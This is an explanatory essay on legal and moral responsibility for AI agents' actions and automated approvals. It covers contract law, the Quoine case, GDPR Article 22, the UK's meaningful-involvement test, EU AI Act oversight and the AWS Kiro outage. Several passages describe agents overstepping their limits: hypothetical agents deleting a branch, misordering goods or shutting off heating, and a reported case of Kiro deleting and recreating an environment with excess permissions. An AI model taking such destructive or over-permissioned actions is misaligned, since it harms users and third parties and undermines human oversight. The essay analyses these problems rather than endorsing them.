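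An agent can now perform the act that is supposed to make the developer responsible. If she asks an agent to finish a feature, it may run `git commit`, an ordinary shell command, and Git will normally record her name as the author because her computer is set up that way. With the `-s` option, Git also adds her Signed-off-by line. An automated reviewer could therefore approve the command that makes her appear to take ownership of the code. The kernel's policy addresses this by forbidding the agent to sign. GitHub's rule would work the same way only if the developer made the commit herself, or at least read it before it left her machine.

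GitHub's Copilot assistant has processed more than 60 million code reviews, according to the company's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, and more than one in five reviews on the site now involve an agent. GitHub advises letting Copilot review first but treating its review as "a prerequisite, not a replacement". The human reviewer adds context that the repository doesn't contain, such as past incidents and the constraints of running the system.

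GitHub's guide describes a review of about ten minutes in which the reviewer follows one important path through the code from beginning to end. Someone who does this can truthfully say that she reviewed at least part of the change. But the guide also tells readers that they have probably already approved an agent's pull request without realizing it, and it cites research in which reviewers felt better about approving agent-written code even though that code contained more redundancy.

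Teams can also let a model give the approval on GitHub. The code-review tool cubic can approve pull requests that it rates as low-risk and in which it finds no problems. Under GitHub's position, the developer who merges the change is still accountable, but she can no longer assume that a colleague has looked at it. The feature is off by default and has a trial mode that submits no real approvals. Each team sets a policy for each repository, so a team that turns the feature on has at least decided which changes a model may approve.

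## When the law treats an automated act as a person's own

A supplier's terms allocate responsibility for an agent's actions between the user and the supplier. They don't bind a shop that receives an order from the agent, or a stranger the agent harms. In those cases, the law needs a rule of attribution, which determines who is treated as having performed an automated act.

Suppose the developer works for a company with eight employees and asks her agent to order 10 security keys, small devices that people plug into a computer when they log in. The keys cost $25 each, but the shop sells them only in boxes of 100. The agent overlooks this and enters a quantity of 10. The automated reviewer compares the order with her message, finds a 10 in both and approves it. The company has now ordered 1,000 keys for $25,000 instead of 10 for $250. Nobody at the company saw the order, and nobody at the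 shop did either, because its website accepts orders automatically.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

In most of the United States, the company can't escape the contract merely by showing that no person looked at the order. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under UETA, two parties' software can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", as West Virginia's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction* words it. A person can also form a contract with the other party's software.

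An "electronic agent" in UETA is a program that can act for someone without her attending to each step. It is a tool, unlike an agent in the traditional legal sense, who is a person with authority to act for another. What the software does for a person counts as her own act, such as an order that her stock-control program places when supplies run low. The intention that a contract normally requires comes from how people program and use the machine. The drafters had software with preset rules in mind, but they foresaw programs that learn from experience and expected courts to take account of them.

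The automated reviewer doesn't affect whether the contract is valid. UETA doesn't require anyone to review the order, so the company would be in the same position if the agent had placed it without review.

UETA does excuse some errors. West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error* lets an individual undo the effect of an error she makes while dealing with another party's software, if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly and return what she received without having benefited from it. This would help someone who typed 1,000 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page, but it doesn't help the developer, because her own agent made the error.

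Another rule applies if the buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors in transmission. If only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of any error the other would have detected by following it too. An automated reviewer that the buyer uses privately isn't an agreed procedure. The ordinary law of mistake governs cases that neither rule covers.

### Unexpected acts under the UNCITRAL Model Law

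The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template that has legal force only where a state enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide that explains each article.

Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute automated actions. If they haven't agreed, it attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person needn't have known about the individual steps the system took.

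The guide distinguishes attribution from liability. Attribution connects the system's output to a person instead of to the machine, and other law then determines what that person owes. So the order for 1,000 keys can be attributed to the company even if another rule lets it refuse to pay.

In its earlier texts, UNCITRAL assumed that the parties programmed or operated their own systems. The Model Law also covers systems that a third party runs and the user barely controls, as is usually the case with Codex or Claude Code. It does not affect any claim the user has against the provider over the system's design or operation.

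Article 8, which is optional for states, protects a party from some unexpected automated actions. For example, a seller can't rely on an automated order if the buyer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. The article applies whether the system worked as designed, had a programming error or was interfered with by a third party, so it could cover an order caused by a prompt injection. Some people who worked on the text thought the article was unnecessary because existing law could deal with such cases.

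The parties can also agree on different rules about unexpected actions. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, as part of a European Law Institute project. The institute had not approved their May draft.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

A Singapore case shows how hard it can be to undo an automated contract, even when the error is obvious. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep trading going. A program set Quoine's prices using prices from other exchanges. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to make the necessary changes to the program, so it lost access to outside prices. The exchange then gradually ran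 out of offers.

Two customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, from Quoine to trade with. On 19 April, Quoine's software calculated that their collateral no longer covered their loans and bought ether for them at the best price available. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, but that price came from B2C2, a trading company whose software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin when it found too few other offers.

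In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2.

Under the exchange's terms, a filled order was "irreversible", and the majority found no other term that let Quoine cancel the trades. It also did not matter that nobody had known about the trades in advance. The majority drew on an English case in which insurers had to honour policies that software had issued before the insurers knew about them.

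Quoine also argued that the two customers had bought by mistake. At common law, one party's mistake makes a contract void only if it concerns a term of the contract and the other party actually knew about it. The judges illustrated the first requirement with an English case from 1871, in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats, thinking they were old. If the contract doesn't specify old oats, the trainer has to take the new ones, even if the seller knew he thought they were old.

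The majority put Quoine's customers in the same position. The customers were mistaken about the circumstances of the trades, not their terms. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but the programs traded at exactly the prices their instructions produced.

### Whose knowledge counted

The majority also considered what B2C2 had known, in case the customers' mistake did count. Equity, the courts' separate power to grant relief on grounds of fairness, requires less knowledge than the common law but also requires unconscionable conduct by the other party. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges examined what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew. Boonen was a director who had designed nearly all of the software.

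They asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or had reason to know that only someone acting under a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit the mistake. They also counted anything he learned later, up to the time of the trades. Otherwise, a programmer could discover that other people were making a mistake, leave the software running to profit from it, and argue in his defence that he had not known about it when he wrote the code.

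Boonen passed this test. He had added the fallback price partly to keep the software running when there were few offers and partly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and hadn't considered the circumstances that might cause one. The next morning, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". He knew by then that something had gone wrong, but the contracts had already been made.

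Quoine wanted the court to ask what the traders would have agreed to if they had met in person just before the trades. The majority refused because the parties had chosen to trade through software and "not to bargain for a right to review, confirm or invalidate" the results. A company that lets its agent place orders without a human check has made a similar choice, and a court that follows *Quoine* is unlikely to add the check afterwards.

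The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, called computers "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He argued that anyone would have recognized a fundamental error, and that the court could still correct it without harming B2C2 or any third party. His approach avoids rewarding B2C2 for a breakdown that its own director recognized immediately. But it makes automated contracts less certain, since a trade might be open to challenge once a person looks at it.

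All the software in *Quoine* was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that "could be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses the harder case of less predictable systems that run without humans in the loop.

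It is unclear who would count as the programmer if the court's test were applied to a language-model agent. The engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic who trained the model know nothing about an order for security keys, and the user who knows about the order wrote none of the software. A court might consider her instructions and settings instead. UNCITRAL's drafters discussed a rule of this kind, which would have allowed a system's design and the circumstances of its use to show what a person intended or knew, but they left the matter to judges.

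Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes legal scholar LH Scholz's view that vague instructions to an algorithmic agent don't show enough intention to support a contractual promise. On that view, "order 10 keys" is a better basis for a contract than "get whatever the team needs". But the shop sees only the order, so it can't tell which instruction the developer gave.

### Can the company refuse the 1,000 keys?

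| Rule | Result for the order |
|---|---|
| UETA on automated contracts | A contract can exist although nobody reviewed the order |
| UETA on errors by individuals | No relief, because the agent made the error |
| Model Law, Article 7 | The order counts as the company's, even if unexpected |
| Model Law, Article 8, where enacted | The company can refuse if it couldn't reasonably have expected the order and the shop had reason to know that |
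| *Quoine*, majority | The order probably stands, unless the shop knew of a mistake about the terms or unfairly exploited one |
| *Quoine*, dissent | Relief is possible if anyone who saw the order would recognize a fundamental error |

The result depends mostly on what the shop had reason to know. In *Quoine*, the price alone showed that something had gone wrong. An order for 1,000 keys at the normal price looks like good business, because large companies buy that many. So even the dissent's reasoning would do little to help the developer's company unless the shop knew more about its customer.

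Suppose the agent had written "10 keys for our office of eight people" in a delivery note. A clerk who read the note beside an order for 1,000 keys should have suspected an error. If only the shop's software processed the note, a court would have to decide whether the shop had reason to know what its own system had received. *Quoine* does not clearly settle this question, because B2C2's software had received nothing that revealed the customers' beliefs.

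The company might satisfy the other condition in Article 8 more easily. That condition depends on whether the user could have expected this particular action, even if she has read about miss rates and should expect an automated reviewer to make mistakes. Participants in the drafting suggested that an action is unexpected if the party would not have made the contract, or would have made it only on fundamentally different terms. A company that wanted ten keys fits that description.

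Under the majority's reasoning in *Quoine*, the company first has to show a mistake about a term, such as quantity. The developer wanted ten, but she never saw the order, so she had no belief about the quantity in it. She believed her agent would order correctly, much as Quoine's customers believed the exchange would work. A court could call this a mistake about the circumstances and enforce the order. It could also distinguish the cases, because the programs in *Quoine* followed their instructions while the developer's agent did not follow hers.

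### Attribution or ratification?

Under the own-approval principle, the developer should treat the reviewer's approval as her own. This resembles ratification in agency law, where a person adopts an act that someone else did on her behalf without authority. The law then treats the act as if she had authorised it from the start. She can ratify in words or through conduct, such as keeping what she received. But ratification generally doesn't bind her if she didn't know the material facts, unless she realised she didn't know them and adopted the act anyway.

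Suppose the company had sent a human assistant to buy ten keys and he had bought 1,000. If the developer counts the keys and then decides to sell the spare ones, she has probably ratified the purchase for the company. If she only signs the courier's form without learning how many keys arrived, she probably hasn't. Under a different rule, the company may still have to pay if it led the shop to believe that the assistant could place such orders.

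Ratification applies to software only by analogy, because it normally concerns the acts of another person, and UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality of their own.

When the user never saw the action, the own-approval principle resembles attribution. It makes her responsible for whatever the reviewer approves, whether or not she knows about it. The phrase "treat as your own" suggests ratification, in which she adopts the action, but that normally binds her only if she knows what she is adopting. The difference matters when auto mode's classifier wrongly infers that she consented. The action is still hers under attribution, but ordinarily not under ratification while she remains unaware of it.

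If a user announces in the morning that she accepts everything the reviewer will approve that day, she is authorising those actions in advance, since ratification applies only to acts that have already happened. If she instead accepts them in the evening without opening the log, that might count as ratification, because she knows she hasn't seen the details. A user whose default setting changed without her noticing has neither authorised the actions in advance nor ratified them.

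She can adopt the agent's act as her own by reading the log and not objecting. If she sees the order for 1,000 keys and does nothing for a month, the shop can argue that she accepted it. Objecting the same day avoids that argument and may let her cancel the order before it ships.

### California's limit on blaming the AI

An agent can also harm people who have no contract with its user. In October 2025, the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell announced the signing of California's AB 316, which removes one defence in such cases (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

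The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. This seems broad enough to include both an agent and an automated reviewer. A user therefore couldn't defend herself by saying that the agent acted on its own, and probably couldn't by saying that the reviewer approved the action on its own.

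But AB 316 doesn't make her liable for everything the agent does. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The person suing still needs a legal basis for the claim, such as California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, which the Senate Judiciary Committee cited in its analysis of the bill. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

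Suppose the customer whose branch the agent deleted sues the developer for negligence in California, and the court accepts that negligence law covers this kind of loss. The developer can't blame the agent's autonomy, but she can argue that using an automated reviewer was reasonable, since auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's test. The customer could reply that a careful developer would also have protected the release branches on the server, which takes a few minutes. This reply is strong because the developer could have used both protections.

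She could also present evidence that the supplier had designed the reviewer badly. AB 316 doesn't force a court to choose between her and the supplier. The ban also applies to the supplier because it developed the AI, so neither of them can blame the software's autonomy, though each can try to show that the other was at fault.

AB 316 adds little in the case of the 1,000 keys. The shop would sue for the price under the contract, and the company already couldn't avoid liability merely by saying that its software had acted alone. Where a state has enacted Article 10 of the Model Law, using an automated system similarly doesn't by itself excuse someone from the consequences of breaking a legal rule.

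### Claims against the supplier in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation from manufacturers and certain other businesses for harm caused by defective products. Claimants must prove the defect, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to the European Parliament, the directive extends the definition of "product" to software.

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left out products released on the 9th. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

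Older products stay under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). This could cause disputes about automated reviewers, because a supplier can replace the model on its own servers while the user keeps the program she installed a year ago. A court may then have to decide whether the replacement was substantial enough for the new rules to apply.

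The directive wouldn't help the company with its unwanted keys, because it covers damage to people, not companies. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists personal injury and damage to property that people use both privately and professionally. A company that has paid for too many keys has suffered neither. It would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, which may limit what it can recover.

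The directive could matter more when an agent controls something in a home. Suppose a man in an EU country lets an agent manage the heating in his flat. While he is away in January, the agent turns the heating off to save money, and an automated reviewer approves. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins his downstairs neighbour's furniture.

The neighbour may have a claim against the man under national law if he was careless, for instance by never setting a minimum temperature. If the agent or reviewer was defective, she may also have a claim against its supplier under the directive. One wrong approval might not prove a defect, particularly if the supplier had warned that the reviewer makes mistakes. But she would have a stronger case if the reviewer routinely allowed agents to turn off heating in freezing weather.

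The man may have accepted responsibility for all the agent's actions when he signed up, and he may tell his neighbour that he treats the reviewer's approval as his own. She can hold him to that, but she never agreed to give up her claim against the supplier, and he can't give it up for her.

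## When the law says that a human took part in a decision

Under the rules of attribution, a company is responsible for an automated order whether or not anyone looked at it. Data protection law, however, gives people some protection against decisions made about them without human involvement, so a regulator or court may have to work out whether a human was really involved.

Most of what a coding agent does falls outside these rules, since deleting a branch isn't a decision about a person. But people also use agents for office work. Suppose the eight-person company that ordered the security keys gets 200 applications for a job. The manager tells an agent to read them, pick the best 15 and send everyone else a polite rejection. The agent writes 185 emails, an automated reviewer approves each one before it goes out, and the manager sees only the shortlist.

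Reviewers such as Auto-review and auto mode's classifier check whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The manager had asked for rejections, so the reviewer correctly allowed the emails. It was not meant to assess whether a particular applicant deserved an interview, and nobody checked that.

### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a French law of 1978, decades before the GDPR, barred courts from basing decisions that assess a person's behaviour solely on automated processing.

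The rule applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and its effects are serious enough. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, a website that automatically turns down a request for credit and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". The 185 rejections are close to the second example.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who simply approves the automated decisions. *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) says that a company can't escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement". The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, wrote the guidelines, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, later endorsed them. Their example is someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Under the guidelines,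 oversight counts only if it is more than "a token gesture" and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data.

The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), made a similar distinction while the UK still applied Article 22. It warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). Routine agreement isn't enough by itself, since reviewers should often agree with a good system, but it means the company has to show that they assessed the outputs. If the manager clicks yes on 185 emails at four seconds each, the log will contain 185 human approvals made in about 12 minutes, and she will struggle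 to show that she considered any of the applications.

Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. That consent has to come from the applicant, so although the manager may accept the reviewer's approvals as her own, she can't waive the applicant's protection.

The contract exception is more promising. The Working Party accepted that a business with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A company with 200 applications would find that harder to argue, because a person can read them in a few days. Even if the argument succeeded, the company would have to let rejected applicants put their case to a human and contest the result.

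In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaching Article 22 and the duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and deactivated others for low ratings, and IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) traces the case to a complaint by 171 French drivers. Uber plans to appeal. It says that it ended both practices by 2022 and that its current policies include human reviews (Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026)). The regulator found that no human had been involved, so the case doesn't show how much a human reviewer must do for a regulator to count her involvement.

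### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

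The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws "strongly" on the score. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The third condition, that the decision have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, was met because the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

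The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's score would be a preparatory act outside Article 22, and SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of the score's logic. The bank might owe her that explanation but couldn't give it, because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores. The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. The Working Party had read it the same way, and Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change that reading.

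The judges based their judgment on how strongly the bank relied on the score, which they took from the Wiesbaden court's description (Verfassungsblog, 2023). They set no standard for how carefully a bank employee must look at a file. They might well rule differently on a bank that often lent to people with low scores after examining their circumstances.

The same reasoning applies to a manager who still clicks to send each rejection but accepts whatever the automated reviewer has approved. The agent's ranking corresponds to the score, and the manager to the bank. If she sends practically every rejection the agent proposes, the ranking determines the outcome, so the decision about each applicant is made before she sees anything. The reviewer's approval adds another automated step between the ranking and her click.

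Her overall approval rate doesn't prove whether she was deciding, however, because most of the agent's proposals may be sound. The Wiesbaden court's finding concerned what happened to people with insufficient scores, so the comparable number for the manager is how many of the agent's proposed rejections she reversed. She has a decent case that she was deciding if she reversed 20 of the 185 after reading the applications, but she needs other evidence if she reversed none.

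The analogy is weaker for the supplier. SCHUFA was a controller, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and it passed its scores to other controllers. A company that runs an agent on its own applicants' data will usually be the controller itself, so the judgment wouldn't make OpenAI or Anthropic the decision-maker merely because one of their models ranked the applicants. A recruitment service that scores candidates and sells the scores to employers looks much more like SCHUFA.

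### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A company may now generally let software make significant decisions about people if it tells them about the decision and lets them give their views, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

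Parliament also wrote a test of human involvement into the amended *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that define what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

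For now, the most detailed reading of the test is draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which the regulator updated on 31 March. According to the ICO, a human whose involvement is meaningful should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
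- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

A person should review every decision. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks because the decisions nobody checks involve no human. It also doesn't count designing the system or entering the data as human involvement in the decision. It gives the example of an HR manager who gets an alert from the clocking-in system about an employee's lateness, reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning. That decision has meaningful human involvement even though software started the process.

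The involvement also has to come before the company applies the decision. If the manager properly reads 20 of the 185 rejected applications before the emails go out, she has taken part in 20 decisions, and the other 165 are still solely automated. Reading all 185 the next morning wouldn't count as taking part in any of them. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the decision is being made, from human intervention, which is a review afterwards at the person's request. A company owes people that later review because the original decision was automated. Reading the log afterwards is still worthwhile, and it may get a good candidate back into the process, but the original rejection remains solely automated.

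The draft does allow one kind of judgment to be made in advance. A business that decides which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, and its system only applies the rule. By the same logic, a company that needs a van driver could have software turn away everyone without a driving licence. An instruction to "pick the best 15" is different because the agent has to evaluate the applicants. The company may not have the same latitude in the EU, where the Working Party classed speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as automated decisions, even though a speed limit is a fixed rule.

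The draft may change. The consultation closed on 29 May. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to publish final guidance in the summer, and a statutory code isn't expected to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases.

Many companies seem not to realise that the rules apply to them. After speaking with 30 employers, the ICO concluded that many of those that automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", in a passage quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. In October 2026, it asked for evidence on how businesses control AI agents. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as reported by Heaton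 (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly covers how companies build a system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers how an organisation reaches a particular decision. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

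The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Awareness is the weakest of these requirements, since a person can know about automation bias and still approve the machine's output too readily. Another article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

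Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The overseer must be able to step in, and the measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Having a person "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, may therefore satisfy Article 14. Where the legislators wanted prior approval, they required it explicitly. For example, if a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a camera, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

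The word "effectively" could still matter for fast, irreversible actions. A stop button is of little use if an agent sends 185 emails in a few seconds, so a provider might have to add a delay or a confirmation step to make oversight effective. That requirement would come from the particular risk, not from a general duty to ask first.

The Act's high-risk category covers AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, where EU safety law requires an outside assessment. It also covers listed uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside both groups, however much damage it could do to a team's server, because its provider intends it for writing and running software.

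But filtering job applications is on the list. A company that uses a general-purpose agent for this may be changing the system's intended purpose, and under the Act the company can then count as the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. A manager who typed a single request into a coding agent probably wouldn't know this. The Act exempts narrow tasks that pose no significant risk, but not systems that profile people.

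She has some time to prepare, because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant in the EU has to rely on the GDPR.

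### Can people do the overseeing?

All these rules assume that a properly placed person can oversee a system. Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect.

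Green also argues that these policies can do harm even when everyone follows them. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and answer its critics by saying that a human makes the final decision, which makes the system look safer than it is. If something then goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who failed to catch the error, even though that official had the least control over the system.

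The test with 1,053 people suggests that his concern extends beyond government, since a rule requiring a click would have recorded human approval for 86% of the dangerous commands. The principle that users should treat the reviewer's approvals as their own could be misused in the same way. A company could use it to name a human approver for every action without giving staff time to check any of them.

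The Working Party and the ICO no longer accept a mere click, but this only partly answers Green. Their criteria concern the reviewer's authority, training and attention, not how many errors she catches. A manager could meet every criterion, read every application and still miss most of the agent's bad rejections. Green argued that asking for "meaningful" oversight doesn't make people capable of it.

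A better reply is that a human can do more than catch errors. Someone the agent rejected because of a gap in her CV can explain to a human that she was caring for a parent, and the human can reconsider with information the agent never had. The human doesn't have to spot a rare mistake among hundreds of routine cases, because the applicant points it out. This is a good argument for the right to human intervention after a decision, but a weaker one for human approval of every decision beforehand.

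Defenders of Article 22 can also say that companies gain nothing by adding a token human, since the decision remains prohibited. In principle, that removes the false legitimacy Green objects to, but someone outside the company still has to find out how the reviewer spends her time. Uber says the practices behind its fine had ended about four years before the Dutch authority imposed it.

Green proposes shifting the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would then review both. Article 14 partly does this by making providers responsible for building systems that people can oversee. A simple test could provide the evidence. The hiring company could plant ten obviously strong applications among the agent's proposed rejections and count how many the manager catches.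 If she catches two, requiring her approval for each rejection gives applicants very little protection.

### An approval adopted in advance

Suppose the manager no longer makes the final click. On Monday, she announces that she will treat every approval the automated reviewer gives that week as her own, and on Wednesday the agent sends its rejections.

| Test | Does her announcement count as human involvement? | Reason |
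|---|---|---|
| Article 22, as the Working Party read it | No | She considered no applicant's data and influenced no individual result |
| The reasoning in SCHUFA | No | Her reliance is total, so the agent's ranking determines the outcome |
| UK test, in the ICO's draft | No | She reviewed none of the decisions before they took effect |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Not by itself | Nobody has to approve each action, but someone must be able to understand, override and stop the system |

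Her best argument is that she exercised judgment on Monday, when she may have read about the reviewer's miss rate, compared it with her own and reasonably decided that it would do better. But she was judging the reviewer before she had read any of the applications, and these tests are about whether a human considered the applicant's case. She would have a stronger argument in the UK if she had set a fixed rule, such as the one about the driving licence, because the software would only have been applying a decision she had already made.

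The announcement could even count against her. To show human involvement, a company has to show that its people sometimes depart from what the software proposes, and she has written that she won't.

Article 14 is the only one of these tests that her arrangement could pass. If she watches the agent work, understands its weaknesses and can stop the emails in time, she may be providing the oversight the Act requires, with or without the announcement.

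If she wants the decisions to be hers, she has to read the applications before the rejections go out. At three minutes each, the 185 would take a little over nine hours. In the UK, provided the agent doesn't rely on sensitive data, she can also lawfully spend less time by leaving the decisions automated, telling the applicants so, and having someone with the authority to change the result reconsider the case of anyone who objects.

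## Who is to blame: theories of responsibility and the AWS outage of December 2025

A court can make a company pay for an automated order, or find that no human took part in a decision, without settling whether anyone is morally to blame. The own-approval principle seems to settle that, since a user who treats the reviewer's approvals as her own would presumably take the blame for the bad ones too. But blame can be hard to assign. After the Amazon Web Services outage of December 2025, Amazon blamed a user, while its critics blamed an AI agent.

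### What happened at AWS

In December 2025, customers in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China could not use Cost Explorer, a service that shows their spending. Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from the Financial Times, which spoke to four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that reporting, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

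Amazon confirmed the outage in February 2026 but disputed this account. A spokesperson told Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters that the disruption was brief. In its public statement, Amazon blamed the outage on user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual work. It added that no customer had asked about the interruption. But TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment.

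Amazon and the Financial Times's sources agree that someone had too much access. Amazon told The Stack that an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected" (a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a job). The sources said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon has since added staff training and made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use.

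The newspaper reported another outage, involving a different Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon says it is "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS. It also says the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service, so something probably did go wrong elsewhere.

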